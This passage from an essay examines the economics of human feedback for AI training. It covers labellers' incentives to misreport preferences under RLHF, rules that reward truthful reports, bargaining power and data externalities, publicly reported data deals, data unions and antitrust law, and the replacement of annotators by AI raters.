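People also have to understand that lying won't help them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that participants in laboratory experiments sometimes misreport their preferences even under strategyproof rules. A simple rule such as "we use the middle answer" may therefore get more honest answers than a better formula that people can't follow.

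### How easy standard RLHF is to manipulate

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels instead of estimating each person's preferences separately. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found that pooling makes RLHF harder to manipulate in one important case. They showed that the pooled model affects people's welfare, on average, as if it answered each question by copying the choice of a labeller picked at random.

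If labellers always choose the response they prefer, nobody gains by lying. Voting for a response you like less only makes the model produce it more often. Labellers also can't exaggerate, because a label records which response they chose but not how strongly they prefer it.

Real choices are less certain. Suppose ten people judge many similar pairs. Nine choose the brief answer 40 percent of the time. You are the tenth, and you slightly prefer the brief answer, so you choose it 60 percent of the time. The model would then choose it 42 percent of the time, or 46 percent if you always chose it. By always choosing it, you would report a slight preference as a strong one, and the Bradley–Terry formula can't detect the exaggeration.

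The result also assumes that people judge the same kinds of questions the finished model will face, and that the model reproduces the mix of choices in the labels. If the developer instead trains it to give the highest-scoring response every time, people can game the training in other ways. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that RLHF can then resemble a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival it beats. Voters can help their favourite by voting against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is the better answer.

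If the model copies a random labeller, a minority of 30 percent gets its way about 30 percent of the time, whereas it would never get its way under a majority vote on each question. But copying a random labeller doesn't account for how much the outcome matters to people. If nine labellers slightly prefer secular replies and the tenth finds them deeply upsetting, the model still gives secular replies nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that in cases like this, the total benefit can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible.

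No case so extreme appeared in four real datasets, including choices by 2,387 Community Alignment annotators. The strategyproof method lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit. But it left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random, as did ordinary RLHF and the model that maximised total benefit. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare protected these annotators but reduced the average. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate how much a response would hurt them.

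### Giving more weight to people who turn out to be right

For questions of fact, a developer can wait for the answer. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study workers who say how likely it is that a road is congested. Official traffic data arrives later, and the platform then multiplies each worker's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error)

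where α is a small number that sets how fast weights change. A worker who thinks congestion is 60 percent likely does best to say so. The expected squared error is 0.24 for a report of 60 percent and 0.40 for a report of 100 percent. A cruder rule can spoil this. If the platform gave full weight to forecasts within 0.2 of the outcome and half weight to those within 0.5, the same worker would double their expected weight by claiming to be at least 80 percent sure.

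Over time, the platform predicts about as well as if it had known from the start which workers to trust. Taking the median also keeps workers honest, but it doesn't reveal which of them are best.

No one will be able to tell from traffic data whether the religious reply was right. Hao and Duan show that if a platform treats the consensus as the truth, as some common methods do, workers can side with the majority to give their feedback more weight. Workers in the minority would then lose influence over the model instead of money.

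### Incentives under each way of paying

If vendors don't dismiss people for unpopular answers, an hourly wage removes the first motive for lying but not the second. The second may not matter for hired annotators who will never use the model, but it does for volunteers, campaigners and communities that want the model to treat them well. Paying per label can make the problem worse. If the model in effect copies a random label, someone who labels twice as many pairs has twice the influence and earns twice as much. A developer can prevent this by capping the number of labels per person or counting each person equally. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments would discourage steering by charging people for their influence, but few annotators would agree to pay.

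Paying contributors based on the model's value brings back the first motive. If a reward model scores the results, as in the Shapley calculations by Tamine and colleagues, contributors earn more by choosing answers that the reward model scores highly. Replacing it with a panel of people may not help. Suppose the developer counts how often the trained model predicts a random panel member's choice. The trained model scores best by always predicting the secular reply, so an honest vote for the religious one can only lower the score. Leave-one-out pay would then work much like agreement pay, except that it would reward contributors for matching the panel instead of a colleague.

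A better test would ask the model to predict percentages. If the model predicted 10 percent support for the religious reply when the true figure was 30, honest votes from the minority would improve the prediction and so earn money. Contributors who knew the model's current estimate could still gain by voting to correct it instead of giving their own view, so the developer should keep the estimate private.

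Members of a group that is paid together can still have reasons to give dishonest feedback. If a cooperative divides its income by hours worked, no member earns more for a particular answer. But the members may all earn more if the next buyer likes what they produce, and they can agree on what to say. A community that wants to steer the model can also ask its members to vote as a bloc. The rules in this section mostly protect against one dishonest person at a time, and those that compare colleagues work worst when the colleagues know each other. A member who disagrees with the rest might also hesitate to say so if the others can see the labels and vote on everyone's share, so a cooperative should keep individual labels secret from its members.

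### Testing honesty with an assistant people keep

To test whether any of these payments makes people more honest, researchers need to know what participants really think. They could first ask participants to judge 30 divisive pairs, telling them that their choices will set up an assistant for their private use, which gives them a personal reason to answer honestly. A few weeks later, participants would judge the same pairs as paid annotators, and the researchers would count how often people with minority views switched to the majority's choice.

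The researchers would randomly assign participants to a flat wage, a bonus for agreement, a chance-corrected bonus, or a flat wage with a request to be honest. Average pay would be the same in all four groups. With 200 people per group, each in the minority on about nine pairs, the trial could detect a difference of roughly four percentage points in how often people stick to a minority view. This assumes they do so about 90 percent of the time under a flat wage, and that individual rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

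A second part could test whether people exaggerate their preferences to steer a shared assistant. Participants would use scales to set how warm their private assistant is, how long its answers are and how readily it mentions religion. They would then do the same for an assistant shared by a group. Some groups' assistants would use the average of the members' settings, and others the median. If people chose more extreme settings for the shared assistant than for their own under the average but not under the median, they would be exaggerating to get their way.

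In both parts, members of half the groups should be able to message each other. A bonus that keeps strangers honest may stop working once they can talk, and a developer would want to know whether it does before offering the bonus to a cooperative.

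## Who has the power to set the price?

Even careful, honest feedback can earn almost nothing if the developer can easily do without it. How much the developer pays depends largely on what it would lose if contributors refused to sell. The table shows that loss for A, B and C.

| Who refuses to sell | Value of the model without them | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | $90 | $0 |
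| C alone | $30 | $60 |
| A and B together | $30 | $60 |
| A and C together, or B and C together | $30 | $60 |
| All three | $0 | $90 |

As long as B is selling, the developer loses nothing by dropping A, so it can offer A barely enough to cover the time the work takes. It can make B the same offer for the same reason.

Suppose every negotiation splits what is at stake equally between the two sides, and ignore the cost of the work. If everyone bargains alone, A and B get nothing, C gets $30 and the developer keeps $60. If A and B form a union while C still bargains alone, the union, C and the developer each get $30.

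A single union of all three could threaten to withhold the whole $90, so it would get $45, which is $15 less than the contributors got by bargaining as two groups. When the two communities bargain separately, each can threaten to take away the extra $30 that combining their feedback creates, so the $30 counts twice. People therefore gain most by organising with others who could replace them. But bargaining as two groups is riskier. If each held out for its full $60, the total price would exceed the model's value and the developer would buy nothing.

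### When other people's data gives yours away

Economists who study personal data have found another reason for low prices, which is that one person's data reveals something about other people. They call this a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a platform trying to predict the behaviour of two very similar users.

Suppose that knowing about each user is worth $1 to the platform. The first user would give up their privacy for 50 cents, and the second only for $3. The first is willing to sell, and that data reveals nearly everything about the second, who then has little left to protect and might as well sell for almost nothing. But the second user's data also reveals the first user's information, so the first can no longer get 50 cents. The platform buys both users' data for almost nothing and gains $2, while the users lose privacy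 that they valued at $3.50.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, studied what happens as the number of people grows. In their model, an intermediary pays consumers for data about how much they would pay for a product, removes their names, and sells the data to the producer, who uses it to set prices. Each consumer receives

3/8 × (G with everyone's data − G without that consumer's data)

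where G measures how much of the variation in people's willingness to pay the data explains. This is another form of pay by marginal contribution. The table applies the formula to a case in which half of that variation is common to everyone, people know exactly what they would pay, and all the quantities follow normal distributions. It treats the model's units as dollars.

| Consumers | Payment to each | Total payments | Intermediary's revenue |
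|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.75 cents | 37.5 cents | $1.38 |
| 100 | 0.375 cents | 37.5 cents | $12.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.0375 cents | 37.5 cents | $125.13 |

When the group grows from ten people to a thousand, they still share 37.5 cents, while the intermediary's revenue grows about ninetyfold. Leave-one-out pay for interchangeable preference labels followed the same pattern.

The result depends on removing consumers' names from the data. If the producer could set a personal price for each consumer, the payment to each would stay above a fixed minimum however many people took part, because other people's data would not fully reveal that consumer's tastes.

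Ichihashi (2021), in *The Economics of Data Externalities*, compared two extreme cases in which a firm buys people's data and the loss of privacy harms them. If any one person's data is redundant given the rest, the firm can buy everyone's for nothing. If the data is useless unless everyone sells, the firm has to compensate each person in full for the harm. When people instead benefit from what the firm learns, it can charge those whose data is indispensable for including it, while those whose data is redundant benefit without paying.

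### How well this applies to preference labels

In these models, people who sell data give up only their privacy, and they lose nothing by selling once others have revealed the same information. A hired annotator mainly gives up time. B has to read just as many answers whether or not A has already read them, so B won't keep labeling for free for long. Redundancy reduces what the developer is willing to pay B, but not what B needs to earn. The wage will probably be close to the least that people in B's position will accept, which can be very low where other work is scarce.

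The models fit ordinary chatbot users better. Clicking a thumbs-up takes a second, and the conversation around it may reveal a lot about the user and about similar people. Someone who refuses to share conversations gains little privacy if millions of similar users share theirs.

Ichihashi's reversed case may apply to communities that want a model to serve them well. If a model will handle a small language badly without feedback from its speakers, they have a reason to give that feedback unpaid. C's labels could then earn nothing because nobody else can supply them.

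The models also assume that people can only accept or reject the buyer's offer. Most annotators are in that position, since vendors post a rate and individuals rarely negotiate it.

Competition between buyers may help annotators more than it helps people selling personal data. Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms doesn't fix the low prices for personal data. Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* gives one reason. If intermediaries paid well, people would sell the same data to several of them and its resale price would fall, so intermediaries offer little from the start. An annotator can't sell the same hour twice, and comparisons of one developer's answers are of limited use to its rivals, so developers that need more annotators have to outbid one another for their time. But the wide gaps between platforms' advertised rates show that this competition is far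 from complete.

### What 73 public deals reveal

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examines who gets the money from AI training data, using 73 publicly reported deals from 2016 to 2025. For each deal, it lists the buyer, seller, type of data, price, and any mention of sharing revenue with the people who made the material. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals.

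Only 16 deals disclosed a sum. Fifteen of them total $677.3 million and mention no share for creators. Six other deals mention a share, but only HarperCollins's book licence gives a figure, $2,500 a book. Jia and colleagues conclude that documented creator royalties round to zero.

The total is a rough estimate. It combines payments over different periods, such as one year of Google's payments to Reddit ($60 million) and five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp ($250 million). Where reports gave a range, the researchers used the lowest figure. Four of the 73 entries are legal disputes, including the one between the New York Times and OpenAI.

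The royalty figure is also unreliable. It counts the $2,500 once, although the licence pays that much for each book. If the licence covered 1,000 books, authors would get $2.5 million, which is still less than half a percent of the total. Some deals that the study lists without revenue sharing do pay creators. Schibsted's journalists get a yearly sum from its OpenAI deal, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that Le Monde's journalists won a 25 percent share through their union. Because prices are missing for 57 deals, the study is better evidence of secrecy than of how much creators receive.

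Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans towards large, English-language and American deals and leaves out private ones. None of the deals is for preference labels, which developers usually order from vendors. A public list of those contracts would need to show both what the developer paid and what the annotators got.

### The case for data unions

Le Monde's journalists got their share because they could bargain together. Lanier, who also argued for treating data as labour, wants everyone who supplies data to have organisations that bargain for them. Xische's *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity* describes his "mediators of individual data", union-like bodies that would handle requests for their members' data and collect the payments. Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl set out the idea in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, and Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner made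 a related case in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make an economic argument for such bodies in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of producing one more unit. For information, that is the cost of a copy, which is almost zero. People who sell information in a competitive market therefore can't recover what it cost them to produce, and eventually stop producing it. Societies have dealt with this before by limiting competition, for example through copyright and patents. Vincent and colleagues think that collective bargaining could do the same for AI data, and would also keep AI companies from accumulating too much power.

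A union's main threat is to withhold data, and the strength of that threat depends on who takes part. Under Bai and colleagues' curve, if refusals had halved a developer's comparisons, the reward model's accuracy would be only about one percentage point lower, and if they had removed nine tenths, it would be about 3.5 points lower. A strike by interchangeable annotators therefore needs almost all of them to join and nobody outside the union to replace them, though a strike by one community with distinctive views could be much smaller. In either case, the developer keeps the labels it already has, so the threat works best when the developer needs fresh labels for a new model.

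A union that sells finished datasets may also struggle to keep its price up, because it can't commit to limiting later sales. *Data Sales and Data Dilution* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2025) argues that even a data monopolist may lack monopoly power for this reason. A buyer will pay less for an advantage that the seller may later offer to the buyer's rivals. Subscriptions restore the seller's power, which suggests that an annotators' union should sell a continuing supply of feedback instead of a finished collection.

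Several proposals would give such bodies legal support. Freedman's *Data Unions* (2023) proposes that democratically elected organisations negotiate with platforms over how the platforms may use people's data. The RadicalxChange Foundation drafted a Data Freedom Act in 2019 centred on collective bargaining, according to its *Solving the Social Dilemma*. Under a more detailed proposal in *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), regulators would certify associations, which would owe their members duties of care and loyalty. Technology companies would have to bargain with the associations in good faith, and a neutral arbitrator would step in if talks failed.

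A duty to bargain would help A and B, because the developer could no longer ignore their association. But Cochrane and colleagues also say that compensation should be proportional to the information each person contributes. If an arbitrator measured each person's contribution by what the model would lose without it, A and B would again get nothing. The arbitrator would instead have to value the association's feedback as a whole and let its members divide the payment.

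### Is a data union a cartel?

Sellers who agree on a price usually break competition law. US law exempts employees who bargain through a union, but many annotators are independent contractors, and it is unclear whether the exemption covers them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (2025) said that an exemption from antitrust law lets gig workers organise for better pay and conditions, even if a firm classifies them as contractors. A post on OnLabor, a labour law blog, argues that the exemption covers anyone who sells only their own services and has made no large investment in specialised equipment. By that test, an annotator with a laptop would easily qualify. In 2022 a federal appeals court let jockeys who were independent contractors rely on one of the laws behind the exemption. But an agency's policy statement doesn't bind the courts, so annotators who agreed on a minimum rate would still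 be taking a legal risk.

Employee status would remove most of that risk. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reported on a lawsuit against a start-up that supplies workers to train models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The suit accuses the start-up of wrongly treating more than 30,000 people as contractors to avoid paying payroll taxes and benefits. If a court agreed, the ruling would also strengthen the workers' claim to bargain collectively.

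Abbott (2026), in *Cartels With Benefits*, opposes extending the exemption to contractors, and lists data trainers among those it might cover. Abbott argues that when contractors push up their price, buyers purchase less, switch to machines or other workers, or charge consumers more. The people with the fewest alternatives then lose work. A common rate may also hurt contractors who would accept less for flexible hours. In a 2023 government survey, 80.3 percent of people whose main job was independent contracting preferred it. The survey result doesn't show they were happy with their pay, and people can want both flexible hours and a union.

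Monopoly pricing can also keep data from developers who would benefit from it, even when sharing it would cost nothing. Suppose a union has a finished dataset worth $90 to a large developer and $40 to a small one, and must charge both the same price. It would earn $80 by selling to both at $40, but $90 by selling only to the large one at $90, so it charges $90 and the small developer goes without. The union could avoid this by charging small developers less, as Kopinor does when it bills by the number of employees.

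Abbott would counter powerful buyers by prosecuting employers that collude and removing barriers to new competitors. This would help if vendors had agreed to hold down rates. It would do little for A and B, whose position is weak even without collusion because each can replace the other.

Abbott describes a compromise by Douglas Melamed and Steven Salop, who would let contractors form authorised bargaining groups, perhaps only in markets where buyers have substantial power. Abbott objects that somebody would have to define the market and measure the buyers' power. Massachusetts avoided this problem by creating a bargaining system for a single industry, app-based ride-hailing. It certified a representative for the drivers in 2026.

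### Defectors and cheaper countries

Members have a reason to break their agreement. Say A and B hold out for $20 each while the developer already has C's feedback. The developer can offer A $25 to sell alone. A gains $5, the developer pays $25 instead of $40, and B gets nothing. B can anticipate this and may offer to sell first for $15. The undercutting can continue until the price barely covers the work.

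A buyer can use the same method on a large group. Bergemann and colleagues analyse a "divide and conquer" scheme in which the intermediary pays the first person fully for the harm of selling, and each later person less, because earlier sellers have already revealed so much. Total payments rise as more people join, but far more slowly than the intermediary's revenue. A union can defend itself by controlling its members' data directly, or by making contracts in which nobody sells until everyone has agreed on terms.

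The developer can also hire people outside the union, perhaps in a country with lower wages. Remotasks's closure of thousands of African accounts shows how quickly a platform can leave a workforce, whatever its reasons. Moving is easiest when the task has the same answer everywhere, such as checking a proof. It's much harder when the developer wants to know what people in Brazil think, because it has to ask people there.

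Jia and colleagues hope that data unions could set minimum standards to prevent a race to the bottom, but they list falling prices for easily replaced data as an unsolved problem. A union of A and B can't raise its price for long if thousands of people elsewhere can supply the same information. The union would have to include most of those people, and a union that large would be hard to hold together.

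### How far can AI replace human feedback?

Developers can also replace annotators with models. An AI rater can compare two answers against written instructions for far less than a person would cost. Anthropic's constitutional AI method, published in 2022, used AI comparisons guided by written principles to train a model to be harmless, while human comparisons still taught it to be helpful. UltraFeedback's ratings all came from a model.

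For some tasks, developers don't need people to judge a model's answers, because a program can run tests on computer code or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek relied heavily on such checks to train the reasoning abilities of its R1 model, released in January 2025. People still have to write the problems and tests, but one test can score millions of attempts.

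These substitutes limit what a union can charge even if the developer never uses them. Suppose an AI rater that costs $5 could produce a model worth $60 without feedback from A, B or C. The developer would gain $55 that way, so the three together could charge at most $35 instead of $90.

Developers rarely publish how many labels they buy, so it is hard to tell how much human labelling AI has replaced. The available figures suggest that demand for experts remains strong. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put Mercor's annual revenue at $450 million in October 2025, equal to about two thirds of the total value of the 15 deals that Jia and colleagues added up. Vendors also still advertise thousands of roles. Some are well-paid roles in mathematics, so automatic checks evidently haven't removed the need for mathematicians, even though mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check automatically.

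However, we can't infer growth from revenue at a single date, and that revenue includes the vendor's share. Pay for less specialised work may be falling, as it did when Mercor replaced its project for Meta, though there is no evidence that AI feedback was the reason.

Jia and colleagues argue that human data will remain necessary because models trained repeatedly on synthetic data can deteriorate, and because specialised fields have too few real examples to imitate. Their argument is about training data in general and doesn't measure how well AI raters perform. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about preference labels. They found that models give a narrow range of responses, which suggests that AI raters may be a poor source of minority opinions and are more likely to replace A and B than C.

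C's advantage may not last, because a developer can use C's labels to train an AI rater that imitates C's community, and then use that rater for later models. C should negotiate either a price that accounts for the training of such raters or a further payment each time the developer uses one.

### Comparing prices before and after people organise

To find out whether organising raises pay, researchers need contract prices from before and after a group of contributors organises, along with prices for a similar group that doesn't. If pay rose from $20 to $26 an hour in the organised group and from $20 to $22 in the other, organising would account for about $4 of the increase.

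They would also need to know how many hours the developer buys. If it would have bought 1,000 hours at $22 but buys only 700 at $26, the group's total income falls from $22,000 to $18,200. Records of the developer's spending on AI raters and on annotators in other countries would show where the missing work went. They would also need to know what the developer pays the vendor, because a raise could come out of the vendor's margin at no cost to the developer.

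Groups that organise may differ from those that don't. For example, people with rare knowledge have more bargaining power and might have won a raise anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing similar groups that organise at different times. The lawsuit over the 30,000 workers could provide a useful starting date if it leads to their reclassification as employees. Massachusetts drivers offer an earlier test of collective bargaining by US contractors, although a ride-hailing company can't move its rides to a cheaper country.

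Vendors and developers keep most of these prices secret. A regulator could require them to report each contract's total fee, duration, hours and payments to contributors, and could then publish averages by field and country. If pay rose after contributors organised and their hours did not fall, buyers had been paying less than they could afford. If the work instead moved quickly to AI raters or to other countries, the contributors had little power to begin with.
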